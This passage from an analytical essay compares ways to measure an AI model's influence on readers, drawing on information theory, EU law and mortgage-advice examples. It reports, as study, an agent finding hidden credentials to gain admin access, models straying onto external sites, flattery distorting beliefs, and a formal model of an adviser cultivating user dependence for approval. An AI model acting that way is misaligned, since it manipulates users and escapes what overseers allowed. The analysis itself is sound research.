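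These numbers are good evidence that a rate below one in a thousand can still be a large problem. However, 76,000 is the number of conversations with the potential for distortion, not the number of people whose beliefs the model changed. One person may have many such conversations. There is also no baseline for what users would have believed without the model. The most common mechanism was flattery, in which the model agreed with beliefs users already held, and some of them would have kept those beliefs anyway.

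The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user acting on a false belief. They found distorted beliefs with such signs in 0.048% of conversations. They think this is probably a lower limit, because people who act on bad advice may never return to mention it. Even these cases do not show what the same users would have done without Claude.

The rate also varies widely by subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for any of the three problems, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Applying the overall rate to an assistant that people use mainly for personal advice would greatly underestimate the total.

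### Whether every change should weigh the same

Adding up effects may hide how concentrated they are and how much each one matters. An average change of 0.1 per reader could mean that one reader in ten made a different decision, or that every reader became ten percentage points more likely to do so. A thousand trivial changes and a thousand ruined friendships also give the same total if the investigator records each as one changed decision.

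Welfare economists have long dealt with a similar problem by giving more weight to people who have less. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, do this for human power. They first measure each person's power, I_h, by how many possible goals that person can attain, and express it in bits. Someone who can choose with certainty between two goals has 1 bit. They then combine everyone's power as follows:

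aggregate power = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

The sum runs over all people h, and the parameter ξ > 0 sets how heavily the measure weights those with the least power. A person with no power adds 1 to the sum, while a very powerful person adds almost nothing. A larger sum means lower aggregate power, so giving more power to people who already have plenty can only slightly offset someone else's loss.

Heitzig and Potham prove an exact version of this. If one person falls from 1 bit to 0, no gain to up to 2^ξ − 1 other people who each start with 1 bit can make up for it. That limit is three people when ξ = 2 and about a million when ξ = 20. They acknowledge that such strong aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea that everyone has certain minimal rights.

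The formula cannot simply replace the sum in a reach measure. Heitzig and Potham designed it as a goal for AI systems, and it measures people's power, not an AI's influence over them. If a model's advice changed 100,000 borrowers' decisions, but they could just as easily have taken the other mortgage, they would lose no power and the score would barely change.

There is also a good reason to leave weights out of the count. A weighted total combines how far an influence extends with how bad it is, so people who disagree about how bad it is could not agree on how far it extends. Hardt and colleagues similarly treat power and harm as separate concepts and say that inferring one from the other takes further argument. Reporting the unweighted total along with the distribution of effects is more useful, because readers can then apply their own weights.

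### How EU law counts users

Legislators have so far relied mainly on how widely a model is deployed. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, but the European Commission can also designate a model using the criteria in Annex XIII. One criterion is reach, and the annex presumes a high impact on the EU's internal market once a developer has made the model available to at least 10,000 registered business users established in the EU. The annex also lists the number of registered end users, but sets no threshold for it.

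The Digital Services Act uses a much larger number. An online platform or search engine with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, can be designated "very large". It must then assess the risks it creates for society, take steps to reduce them and pay for independent audits.

It is less clear how this law applies to chatbots, which are not obviously platforms or search engines. OpenAI publishes EU figures for ChatGPT's search function, which had about 120.4 million average monthly users in the six months to the end of September 2025, well over twice the threshold. In late 2025 the Commission was still assessing whether to designate the service. A designation could cover the search function alone or the whole chatbot, and this choice would considerably affect how many conversations fall under the law.

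User thresholds are practical because companies can report user numbers before anyone has measured an effect, and the duties that apply above a threshold are partly meant to reveal those effects. But a threshold is based only on the number of users, and the total effect also depends on how much each user is affected, so a model whose advice everyone ignores could still exceed it.

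## Third view: influence is counted in distinguishable outcomes

User thresholds and totals of changed decisions are both numbers of people, and neither depends on how much choice the model has over what those people do. Suppose a town of a million residents has a flood siren and an operator who can telephone every house. Both reach everyone, and residents obey both equally. Whoever controls the siren can bring about two outcomes, an evacuation or an ordinary day. The operator can evacuate any selection of households. On the third view, the operator has far more influence because the operator can choose among far more outcomes.

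The idea comes from work on animals and robots. Jung and colleagues give the example of a goalkeeper who waits for a penalty in the middle of the goal, where he can dive either way. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, compare the sugar around a bacterium, a chimpanzee's rank in its group and the money in a person's bank account. More of each means more options, and channel capacity expresses all three in bits without anyone having to decide which outcomes are good. An ability to choose what readers do would be a similar resource, and could be worth measuring before anyone has used it. None of these researchers applied the measure to a chatbot's readers, so the calculations below extend their work.

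### One reader, then a million

In the mortgage example, a reader who hears "fixed" takes a fixed rate with probability 0.6, and a reader who hears "variable" does so with probability 0.4. Either way, the decision differs from the advice 40% of the time. Before seeing the reply, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the decision if the two recommendations are equally likely. Afterwards the observer still has

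H(0.4) = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.971 bits

The capacity for one reader is therefore 1 − 0.971, or about 0.029 bits.

Now suppose the model can choose each of n replies separately and the readers do not affect one another. Write X₁ to Xₙ for the replies and Y₁ to Yₙ for the decisions. Then

I(X₁…Xₙ; Y₁…Yₙ) = H(Y₁…Yₙ) − Σ H(Yᵢ|Xᵢ) ≤ Σ I(Xᵢ;Yᵢ)

The equality holds because each decision depends only on that reader's own reply. The inequality holds because the uncertainty about the decisions together is at most the sum of the separate uncertainties. The two sides are equal if the model picks the replies independently, so the capacities add. A million readers carry 1,000,000 × 0.02905, or about 29,000 bits.

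This means the model could in principle choose among nearly 2²⁹⁰⁰⁰ patterns of advice, and someone with the complete mortgage records could work out which one it chose. An observer can't reliably infer the advice from one reader's choice, but can from the choices of a large group. For example, the model could divide the readers into 1,000 blocks of 1,000 and give everyone in a block the same advice. About 600 people in a block would take a fixed rate if advised to, and about 400 if advised otherwise, so an observer would confuse the two less than once in a billion times. This crude code stores 1,000 bits, one per block, and better codes can store close to 29,000.

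### When everyone gets the same recommendation

If the model makes one choice, M, and every reply follows from it, the decisions cannot carry more information about M than M contains:

I(M; Y₁…Yₙ) ≤ H(M) ≤ log₂ k

Here k is the number of alternatives. A choice between "fixed" and "variable" gives at most 1 bit, and a choice among a thousand different recommendations gives at most about 10 bits, no matter how many people read the result.

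With few readers, chance variation makes it harder to tell which recommendation the model gave. Among ten readers, the expected number of fixed-rate mortgages is six after one recommendation and four after the other, but five is common after both, and the ten decisions together carry only about 0.25 bits. A hundred readers' decisions carry about 0.92 bits, and 1,000 readers' decisions carry 1 bit to within a millionth. The other 999,000 readers in the example therefore add almost nothing.

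Many cases fall in between. For example, a model could give one recommendation in each country, or one to the customers of each bank. In the next table, the million readers form groups of equal size, and the model chooses a recommendation separately for each group.

| Separate choices | Readers sharing each choice | Bits per choice | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1,000 |
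| 10,000 | 100 | 0.92 | 9,200 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 0.25 | 24,700 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 0.029 | 29,000 |

If the model tosses a coin for each choice, it changes about 100,000 decisions in every row. Gross influence, as the second view counts it, therefore stays the same, while the number of bits rises by a factor of 29,000 across the rows. Which row fits a deployed chatbot depends on whether we count each reply as a separate choice or count only the choice of model.

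Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-Action Loops of Multiple Agents*, found the same pattern for two agents in one environment, or one agent with two ways of acting on it. When the two actions affect separate parts of the environment, correlating them can only reduce the information that gets through. Two switches for two lamps carry 2 bits if someone sets them independently and 1 bit if both are always in the same position.

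The rule changes when the actions interact. A couple buying a house might ask the model separately, follow the advice if both replies match, and toss a coin if they differ. Independent replies then carry at most 0.5 bits about the couple's mortgage, but matching replies carry 1 bit. Capdepuy and colleagues studied a channel of this form. Across a large sample of small channels, they found none in which coordination more than doubled the capacity. They also proved that, in an environment without memory, two agents who coordinate through a shared source cannot send any information beyond what the source contains. For the couple, the gain from matching replies comes from the model's shared policy and cannot be attributed to either conversation alone.

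### What a model could do and what it does

Capacity measures the model's potential influence, regardless of what it actually recommends. Salge and colleagues contrast this potential flow with causal information flow, in which the investigator specifies how often each action occurs. If the investigator uses the model's own frequencies, the result is the actual flow, which can be very different from the capacity. The following figures assume that the model chooses each reply independently.

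| Share of replies recommending "fixed" | Actual flow in bits | Decisions changed | Net change in fixed-rate mortgages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 29,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 90% | 10,500 | 100,000 | +80,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 100,000 | +100,000 |

A model that always recommends a fixed-rate mortgage transmits no information, like the lever that is always up, even though it changes 100,000 decisions. A model that answers at random transmits as much information as the channel allows, but its answers affect only which borrowers have which mortgage.

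Actual flow is zero in the last row because it compares a model's replies with the model's own usual behaviour, not with what would happen without the model. This makes it a poor measure of reach in a case that worries many people, where one system gives everybody the same advice year after year.

Potential flow avoids the problem because it depends only on how readers would respond, so it is 29,000 bits in all three rows. It resembles performative power, which also concerns what a firm could do. But most of the 2²⁹⁰⁰⁰ patterns differ only in which individuals take which mortgage, and it is hard to see why anyone would want to choose among them.

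The figure also depends on what the model knows. Salge and colleagues report that when an agent can tell which situation it is in, its average capacity never falls and often rises. Suppose the model and the observer both know which 200,000 readers will do as the model recommends. Each of those readers carries a full bit and the rest carry none, so the total is 200,000 bits. That is nearly seven times the earlier figure, although no reader has become easier to persuade. This matters in practice because an assistant that remembers past conversations can learn who tends to take its advice.

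### Measurements in groups of agents

Researchers have calculated empowerment for groups, but mostly for agents moving in a simulated space. In an early study, *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007), Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv put two agents on an eight-by-eight grid. The agents' empowerment rose as each sensed more of the other's position. It was also higher when the agents could block each other than when they could not collide, unless they were so large that they could hardly move.

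Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) give the most developed version in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*. They treat each agent's actions as a signal to its own future state and everyone else's actions as noise. Each agent then adjusts its behaviour to the others until none can raise its own capacity by changing alone.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joined two pendulums, each with its own motor. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to swing upright and hold the other back. When the motors were similar in strength, both pendulums could get upright. When one agent worked to increase the other's capacity instead of its own, the other got upright even with motors that had been too weak before.

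The second experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents, each able to adjust its heading. Under the standard flocking rule, the agents gradually align, and each loses most of its control over its direction. When every agent instead acted to keep its capacity high, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions.

These results are about how much control agents have over themselves. A measure for chatbots would need to capture influence over others. Shah and colleagues note that empowerment could in principle measure this too, but they leave it to future work. Their method would also have to change, because it approximates the dynamics by a linear response to small pushes, and a reader's response to an argument may be nonlinear or large.

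### Measurements on language models

The closest work on language models is Song and colleagues' method for estimating effective empowerment from transcripts. The method uses the model's real policy, so it measures actual flow. The values are small because each one covers a single action. In a grid game, models averaged 0.19 bits when they wrote out their reasoning before acting and 0.01 bits when they did not.

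Song and colleagues also tested whether the measure can detect an agent gaining access to something. They changed a web-browsing task so that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could use a shop's administration panel. It logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Entering valid details scored 0.27 bits on average, while invalid attempts scored slightly below zero. The true quantity cannot be negative, so the negative score is an error of the estimation method. A monitor could use such a jump to detect that an agent has gained new powers without a list of every power to look for.

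The failures are just as relevant to counting influence. One model scored well on tasks involving a copy of Reddit even though it did badly at the tasks, partly because 40% of its runs left for real external websites, where it reached many different pages. In a customer-service test, smaller models invented invalid commands, and the variety of resulting error messages raised their scores above a larger model's. In both cases, the models' actions had varied effects that were useless for the task.

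Song and colleagues say their measure does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs, decisions and actions. They also had no population of readers to study.

Other work on language models measures the user's options. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that completes only text another model can predict, so that the programmer can skip routine code and concentrate on design decisions. Such an assistant could give users more control while having little influence on what they decide, so its score on a measure of their options would not show how much it influences them.

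### Whether a better choice of outcome solves the problem

The obvious objection to the third view is that bits don't measure stakes. Advice on which of two fonts to use and advice on which of two cancer treatments to have both carry 0.029 bits per reader if people follow them as often as the mortgage advice. Bits also don't reflect the number of readers when everyone gets the same recommendation, since the total is 1 bit for a thousand readers or a billion. Heitzig and Potham make a related argument against using channel capacity to measure human power, which is that it has no clear connection with people's ability to achieve goals and includes no rule for combining it across several people.

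Defenders can reply that the investigator chooses the outcome. If what matters is how many borrowers take a fixed rate, the outcome should be that total, regardless of who they are.

The mortgage example makes it possible to test this. By choosing how many readers hear "fixed", the model can move the expected total anywhere between 400,000 and 600,000. Chance adds variation with a standard deviation of about 490. For a range this wide compared with the noise, the capacity is approximately

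log₂ [ 200,000 / (4.13 × 490) ] ≈ 6.6 bits

The factor 4.13 is √(2πe), which comes from the entropy of a bell curve. The model can reliably select about 100 different totals, or 6.6 bits. With the same model and readers, the figure was 29,000 bits when the outcome was which readers take a fixed rate, rather than how many do.

That is an improvement, because patterns with the same total no longer count as different. The number of readers now matters too, but only slightly. The range of possible totals grows in proportion to the number of readers, while chance variation grows with the square root of that number, so a hundred times as many readers allow ten times as many distinguishable totals, which adds 3.3 bits. With 100 million readers, the model could change 10 million decisions instead of 100,000, and its score would rise from 6.6 bits to about 10. If it has to give everyone the same recommendation,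 the score stays at 1 bit.

Stakes are harder to include. Suppose a fixed rate costs each borrower £50 a year more than a variable rate in one country and £5,000 more in another. Recording the outcome in pounds does not affect the capacity, because multiplying every total by a constant doesn't change which outcomes an observer can tell apart.

An investigator could instead record the cost in steps and ignore smaller differences. In steps of £100 million, the £50 case has a range of only £10 million and scores zero if that range falls within one step, while the £5,000 case covers about ten steps and scores about 3.3 bits. In steps of £1 million, the scores are about 3.3 and 10 bits. This method takes the stakes into account, but with the smaller steps a hundredfold difference in money becomes a difference of only about 6.6 bits. Both scores also depend on the step size, which information theory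 doesn't determine, so somebody has to judge which losses are too small to matter.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a more general limit. In its example, a person acts through an interface that an AI system controls, and mutual information measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal from what happens. If someone rewires the interface so that every attempt produces the outcome belonging to a different goal, the mutual information stays the same, although the person now never succeeds.

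The mortgage channel has the same property. If readers distrusted the model so much that 60% of those who heard "fixed" took a variable rate, and 60% of those who heard "variable" took a fixed one, the capacity would still be 0.029 bits per reader. This is partly an advantage in a measure of reach, since a backlash is also an effect. But we couldn't tell from the capacity alone whether the model was a trusted adviser or one whose advice pushes people the other way.

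Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also construct cases in which an interface has unlimited capacity over details irrelevant to all of the person's goals, and therefore scores higher than one that would let the person achieve any of them. For a chatbot, such details might include which synonyms readers pick up and use in their own emails. A model could affect millions of these choices, each in a slightly different way, and these effects could add up to more bits than its influence on every mortgage in the country.

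## Fourth view: the model passes on other people's influence

On the fourth view, a language model is closer to a library, a printing press or a market than to an agent. The influence that reaches readers belongs to the people who wrote its training texts, the developer, the operator (a business that builds a service on the model and gives it instructions) and the readers who asked. If readers pick up a synonym from a chatbot, for example, the word originally came from texts that people wrote, and so did most of what the chatbot can tell them about mortgages.

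*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models combine two older kinds of technology. Cultural technologies, such as writing, print and internet search, let people use information that others have gathered. Social technologies, such as markets, bureaucracies and elections, also condense that information so that very large numbers of people can coordinate. A price summarises who can make a product and who wants it, and buyers can act on the price without knowing these details. The summary is lossy, meaning nobody can recover all the details from it.

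Farrell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. They describe this as a "technically mediated relationship" with thousands of earlier job applicants, millions of other letter writers and the workers who rated the model's outputs during training. They think people mistake the system for an agent because people have long used characters in stories to pass on information, and they call chatbots the successors to Hercules, Anansi and Peter Rabbit.

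They think that seeing models as cultural technologies gives more reason to expect a large impact, since print, another such technology, helped bring about the French Revolution. They also accept that future systems could be agents, able to act on a changing world and revise their beliefs about it, but in early 2025 they wrote that AI was still very far from this. That assessment now looks dated, since programming agents run code, read the results and change their plans. Their claim about where the influence comes from doesn't depend on that assessment.

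Farrell and Shalizi add in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that anyone with the right access to a model and its training texts can trace an output back to individual sources and their authors. Dividing the credit among those authors would be as hard as dividing it among rival models that give the same advice, because deleting any one of thousands of similar articles would not change the model's advice.

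### Which way information flows in a conversation

In a conversation, the first source to separate out is the reader. Directed information, which James Massey defined in 1990 by adapting an idea of Hans Marko's from 1973, splits the information two parties share into a flow in each direction. Let U₁, U₂ and so on be the user's messages, and let R₁, R₂ and so on be the model's replies, with each message coming before the reply of the same number. Then

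I(U→R) = Σ I(U₁…Uᵢ ; Rᵢ | R₁…Rᵢ₋₁)

Each term is how much the user's messages so far reveal about the next reply, beyond what the earlier replies already reveal. The flow in the other direction is

I(R→U) = Σ I(R₁…Rᵢ₋₁ ; Uᵢ | U₁…Uᵢ₋₁)

The two flows add up exactly to the mutual information between everything the user wrote and everything the model wrote.

A short dialogue about mortgages has three steps:

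1. The user asks a question. Half of users lean towards a fixed rate and half towards a variable one, and the wording always gives the leaning away.
2. The model recommends what the user leans towards nine times in ten. As with the lever whose wiring failed one time in ten, 0.53 bits get through, here from user to model.
3. The user announces a decision. As before, one user in five does what the model recommends and the others follow their leaning. An observer who has read the question has only 0.14 bits of uncertainty about the decision, and reading the reply halves this. About 0.07 bits flow from model to user.

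The total is 0.60 bits, and nearly nine-tenths of it flows from the user to the model. An observer who compared only the replies with the decisions would also find about 0.60 bits of shared information, and might attribute it all to the model.

Changing the model's rule shows what directed information can and can't detect.

| What the model recommends | Bits from user to model | Bits from model to user | Decisions changed per million users |
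|---|---|---|---|
| What the user leans towards | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, nine times in ten | 0.53 | 0.07 | 20,000 |
| Fixed or variable, at random | 0 | 0.11 | 100,000 |
| Fixed, to everyone | 0 | 0 | 100,000 |
| The opposite of the user's leaning | 1.00 | 0 | 200,000 |

The first row supports the fourth view, because a model that always agrees with its users passes their own opinion back to them and changes nothing. However, the last row has the same two flows as the first and the largest effect. An observer who has read the question can fully predict the reply, so directed information attributes the whole reply to the user. But the user did not supply the rule that turned a leaning towards fixed into advice to choose variable. Detecting the effect of that rule requires a comparison with a model that follows a different rule.

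Hidden causes are another problem. In his notebook *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021), Shalizi doubts that such measures capture causation, because they seem to ignore confounding. He says Maxim Raginsky's work linking directed information to causal graphs has made him less sure of this objection. If the model guesses a leaning that the user has not stated, some of the flow that seems to run from model to user will come from the user.

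Researchers can already estimate a quantity closely related to directed information from transcripts. *Information Dynamics of Language Communication* (Goodall, Luppi and Mediano, 2026) uses a language model to predict what one speaker will say, with and without access to what the other has said. The flow is how much that access improves the prediction. In 300 conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the flow averaged 1.70 bits per token from persuader to listener and 0.05 in the other direction. In therapy sessions, the flow from therapist to client was 1.62 in sessions that experts had judged poor and 0.76 in those judged good, where therapists are supposed to follow the client's lead.

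These figures measure how well one person's words predict another's, which is different from persuasion. When persuaders told personal stories, the flow to the listener fell, but Goodall and colleagues warn against concluding that the stories didn't work. They suggest that the method could later be used on conversations between people and AI. A low flow from chatbot to user would be some evidence for the fourth view, provided researchers also checked what users did afterwards.

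### Plasticity, the other half of empowerment

The original definition of empowerment assumed an agent that carries out a series of actions without reacting to the results. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) reports that in 2011 Philippe Capdepuy used directed information from actions to observations to extend the definition to agents that do react. In *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025) reversed the direction. They defined an agent's plasticity as the maximum directed information from its observations to its actions over a chosen set of environments, so an agent that always does the same thing has zero plasticity.

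Abel and colleagues prove that an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and that its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. If two people play poker, for example, one player's ability to influence the other equals the other's ability to be influenced. Likewise, a chatbot's plasticity is its user's power over it. This makes part of the fourth view precise, because the more a model's replies depend on the question, the more of their content comes from the person asking.

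They also prove that an agent can't maximise both quantities over the same period. In the mortgage dialogue, for example, a reply of "fixed" or "variable" holds at most 1 bit, which the two flows have to share. When the model always agrees with the user, the question takes up the whole bit, leaving none for any flow back.

Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has some plasticity and some empowerment. An ordinary chatbot easily meets this condition, but so does a library catalogue, which responds to a search and affects what the reader sees next. The condition is therefore too weak to settle whether a model is more like a catalogue or a person.

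It also leaves out goals, which many people would expect an agent to have. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that the information events carry about a person's goal can't exceed the directed information from that person's actions to those events, which can't exceed the person's empowerment. The influence can be large even when the events carry no information about a goal. If the same reasoning applies to chatbots, showing that a model has no goals of its own would not show that its influence is small.

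### Credit for what each link adds

A different method divides the credit along a chain. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2020) starts with an example in which a delay to train A delays train B, which then delays train C. B's intrinsic contribution to C's delay includes only the delay that B added to the delay caused by A.

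In general, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term, N, for everything those causes do not determine. The intrinsic causal contribution of variable j to an outcome Z is how much the uncertainty about Z falls when someone learns j's own noise:

contribution of j = Var(Z | N_T) − Var(Z | N_j, N_T)

Here T is the set of noise terms already known, and Var is the variance, which can be replaced with entropy. If the answer depends on the order in which one learns the noise terms, Janzing and colleagues average over all orders.

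Suppose that borrowers also ask how many years to fix their rate for, and the advice passes through three links:

published advice → model's reply → borrower's choice

The published advice varies between kinds of borrower, with a standard deviation of 2 years. The model repeats it with deviations of its own, which have a standard deviation of 1 year, and borrowers depart from the reply with a standard deviation of 2 years. If the three variations are independent, their variances add up:

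2² + 1² + 2² = 9

The published advice gets 4/9 of the credit, the model 1/9 and the borrowers 4/9. If the model copied the advice exactly, it would get nothing. But if an investigator overlooked the published advice, the model would be credited with its share and appear to contribute 5/9.

An ordinary intervention, which sets the model's reply directly, also gives 5/9 because it covers everything that passes through the reply. Janzing and colleagues regard both answers as valid. For example, when three authors each add a section to a document, the second contributes one section but could also have corrected the first. Likewise, the driver of a bank's money van could greatly affect the bank's revenue by stealing the money, but an ordinary account of what determines revenue would leave this out. For a chatbot, intrinsic contribution concerns where the content of the replies came from, not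 what changes when the replies change.

The method has a serious gap when applied to chatbots, a use Janzing and colleagues did not attempt. If the model added three years to every recommendation, borrowers would fix for three years longer, but the variance and the model's share would stay the same. An investigator can count this shift by adding the developer's choice of training as another link and comparing several possible choices, but the method then credits the shift to the developer.

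If the chain goes back far enough to include the training texts, the developer's decisions, the operator's instructions and the user's question, the model is left with only the randomness in training and in choosing words. But a human mortgage adviser would lose credit in the same way if the chain included the adviser's teachers, employer and upbringing. The intrinsic contribution always depends on how far back the investigator begins, so a small share for the model can't by itself show that the model is only a relay.

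### Whether Claude's answers change with the reader

A more practical test is to change what goes into a conversation and see whether the model's position changes. *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?* (Pourdavood, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, on 55 World Values Survey questions chosen because countries disagree most on them, about subjects such as religion, gender roles and military rule.

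The model first answered each question directly, five times. It then gave advice on a realistic dilemma based on the question, such as how a father from a traditional family should respond when his son says he is gay. The model received each request once without a location and once for each of 12 countries, named in an opening such as "I'm writing to you from Egypt". Another copy of Claude rated where the 715 replies fell on the survey's scales. A person also rated 40 of them, and the two sets of ratings agreed closely.

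Naming a country made little difference. The average shift had an effect size of 0.108, about half of what researchers conventionally call small, and no single country's shift was statistically significant. For 545 pairs of questions and countries, Pourdavood could compare the direction of any change with real survey data. The rating changed in 138 of these pairs (25%), and 60% of those changes were towards the named country's views.

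Pourdavood also removed the system prompt, which had told the model it was taking a survey. Refusals rose from 14.9% to 44.4% of responses. But on the 33 questions the model answered both with and without the prompt, its two sets of answers correlated at 0.98. The prompt affected whether the model gave an opinion far more than which opinion it gave.

Claude's answers were most similar to those of Germany, the Netherlands and New Zealand. On 31 of the 47 questions with enough repeated answers, they fell outside the range of the 90 national averages. On whether homosexuality is justifiable, for example, Claude chose 10 out of 10, while the highest national average was 9.02. Anyone who answers 10 is also outside that range, so the result is less extreme than it sounds. A model that always reported the most common answer in a liberal country could answer 10 without adding any opinion of its own.

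The study is good evidence that briefly mentioning the reader's country does not determine Claude's position, but it does not show that nothing in a prompt could. Pourdavood calls mentioning a country a minimal change and says a fuller description of local norms might have more effect. Removing an instruction to answer a survey is also very different from telling a model to defend the other side.

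In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers told chatbots to argue either that a conspiracy theory was true or that it was false, so the instruction determined which way the chatbots tried to persuade people. Developers can also build a slant into a model. Farrell and Shalizi note that Chinese models such as DeepSeek are trained to avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre, and that companies can quickly update hidden prompts. They also note that people already try to manipulate training data to push models one way or another.

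### A stable position and its source

Someone who thinks the model adds something of its own can point out that Claude's position stayed much the same whoever was asking. A defender of the fourth view can reply that the position is still Anthropic's, because Anthropic trains its models on principles written by identifiable people. Answers from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller Anthropic model, correlated at 0.956 with Sonnet's, as one would expect if the position came from something in their shared training. The study makes the person asking a less likely source of the position, but it doesn't establish which people deserve the credit, because Pourdavood could not separate the effects of the written principles, the training texts and the human ratings.

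Opponents of this view reply that a model which selects what to pass on is more than a relay. The history of grain trading, which Farrell and Shalizi use to show how simplified categories create winners and losers, illustrates this. In nineteenth-century Chicago, merchants sorted grain into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect it. Grain elevator owners then mixed just enough good grain into poor grain to sell it at a higher grade, at the farmers' expense. The farmers had grown all the grain, but the grades and the mixing affected who made money from it. Similarly, a model that has learned from thousands of conflicting articles about mortgages and recommends a fixed rate has made a selection, perhaps one that no author, developer or operator intended.

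The fourth view is therefore more useful for dividing up influence than for justifying a model share of zero. The operator's share, like the model's, depends on the baseline. A bank might instruct the model in the mortgage example to recommend a fixed rate to everyone. That instruction changes no decisions if the model would have done so anyway, and 200,000 if it would have recommended a variable rate to everyone.

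## How a reader who can refuse fits into the formulas

The views first differ over the reader in the middle of the chain, who can accept or reject the model's advice. Such a reader might block the model's influence, weaken it or pass it on to the world. In the formulas, a reader blocks influence only if they would act with the same probabilities whatever the model replied. A reader who could refuse the advice every time but follows it one time in five therefore still passes on some of the model's influence.

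### What a noisy step does to information

Information about the model's choice can only fall as it moves along the chain. If U affects X, X affects Y, and U has no other route to Y, then

I(U;Y) ≤ I(U;X)

The data-processing inequality implies that a reader's decision cannot reveal more about the model's policy than the reply did, whatever the reader does with the reply.

Polyanskiy and Wu (2015), in *Strong data-processing inequalities for channels and Bayesian networks*, survey stronger versions, which set a minimum on the loss. If a step reverses a yes-or-no choice with probability f, at most (1 − 2f)² of the information gets through. If a careless clerk at the lender reverses one mortgage choice in ten, the final mortgage matches the advice 58% of the time instead of 60%, and the information per reader falls from 0.029 bits to about 0.0185. That is just under the limit for f = 0.1, which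 is 64% of the original information.

The clerk reduces the effect on behaviour by less. If the model recommends a fixed rate to everyone, the advice now adds 80,000 fixed-rate mortgages instead of 100,000, a fall of a fifth. Polyanskiy and Wu show that the difference two messages can make to probabilities is multiplied by 1 − 2f, rather than by its square. The reader is a step of the same kind, with f = 0.4. So in the mortgage example a reader passes on a fifth of the difference between two replies (the compliance rate, ε), but at most 4% of the information (ε²). If compliance halved, the second view's total would halve, and the third view's would fall to about a quarter.

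The inequality does not limit the consequences of the surviving information. One of the million readers may manage a pension fund and apply the advice to its investments. That decision carries the same 0.029 bits as any other reader's, but it affects the savings of thousands of people.

The inequality also fails if the model can affect the outcome other than through the conversation. For example, if a newspaper reports what the model usually recommends, a reader's choice of mortgage may carry more information about the model's policy than their own conversation did.

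### Reliance that grows with use

So far ε has been a constant. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, lets it change with every message. The paper is a response to "boxing", the idea that an AI system is safe if it can only answer questions, because people can always ignore the answers. Oberman's objection is that this freedom applies to a single exchange, while reliance can build up over many. The model has two equations. In the first, the next state of a person's affairs, x, depends on a mixture:

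xₜ₊₁ ~ (1 − εₜ) T₀(· | xₜ) + εₜ D(· | xₜ, mₜ)

T₀ gives the probabilities when the person does what they would have done anyway, and D gives them when the person does what message m recommends. The mortgage example is one round of this model with ε = 0.2. The second equation describes how reliance changes:

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ) εₜ + η(mₜ) (1 − εₜ)

Here δ is the rate at which reliance fades, and η(m) is how strongly a message m builds it. Oberman expects η(m) to be high for flattering or engaging messages. The factor 1 − ε slows the growth of reliance as it nears its maximum. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking an assistant's directions because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone.

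If every message builds reliance equally, ε approaches η/(η + δ). With η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this limit is two-thirds, and a reader who starts at 0.2 reaches about 0.57 after ten rounds. If the messages then stopped building reliance, ε would halve in about 14 rounds.

Oberman proves that the influence of one message is proportional to ε. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between two situations in the probability of any event:

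distance from default with advice = ε × distance from default if the person always obeyed

A reader who was going to take a variable rate therefore has a 20% chance of switching when the model recommends a fixed one. The average over all readers is 0.1, which matches the firm's performative power when everyone gets the same answer.

A small ε can still have large consequences over time. In another of Oberman's examples, a person starts in a good state, and following the advice once puts them in a bad state they can never leave. If ε stays at 0.05 and the advice is always bad, the chance that they are still in the good state drops below a half after 14 rounds.

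### Why sixteen rounds differ from fifteen

Oberman next asks when an adviser that earns approval would try to build reliance. In each round it can either give the most helpful answer or "cultivate", which means sending a slightly less useful message that makes the person more dependent. Cultivating immediately lowers approval by 0.1. It also raises ε from 0 to 0.01, which adds 0.01 of approval in every later round because people who rely on an adviser rate it more highly. The adviser values each round at 95% of the one before, and in this example reliance does not fade.

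In a session of fifteen rounds, there are fourteen later rounds in which to recover the cost:

0.01 × (0.95 + 0.95² + … + 0.95¹⁴) ≈ 0.097

This is less than 0.1, so cultivating does not pay. A sixteenth round brings the total to about 0.102, and now it does.

If the relationship lasts sixteen rounds, the adviser's best strategy is to cultivate once, at the start, which leaves ε at only 0.01. With the same numbers but no end to the relationship, the adviser would cultivate for 64 rounds, until ε reached about 0.47, and then stop. The example shows that the length of a relationship can create an incentive to cultivate, but the number sixteen depends entirely on the values Oberman chose.

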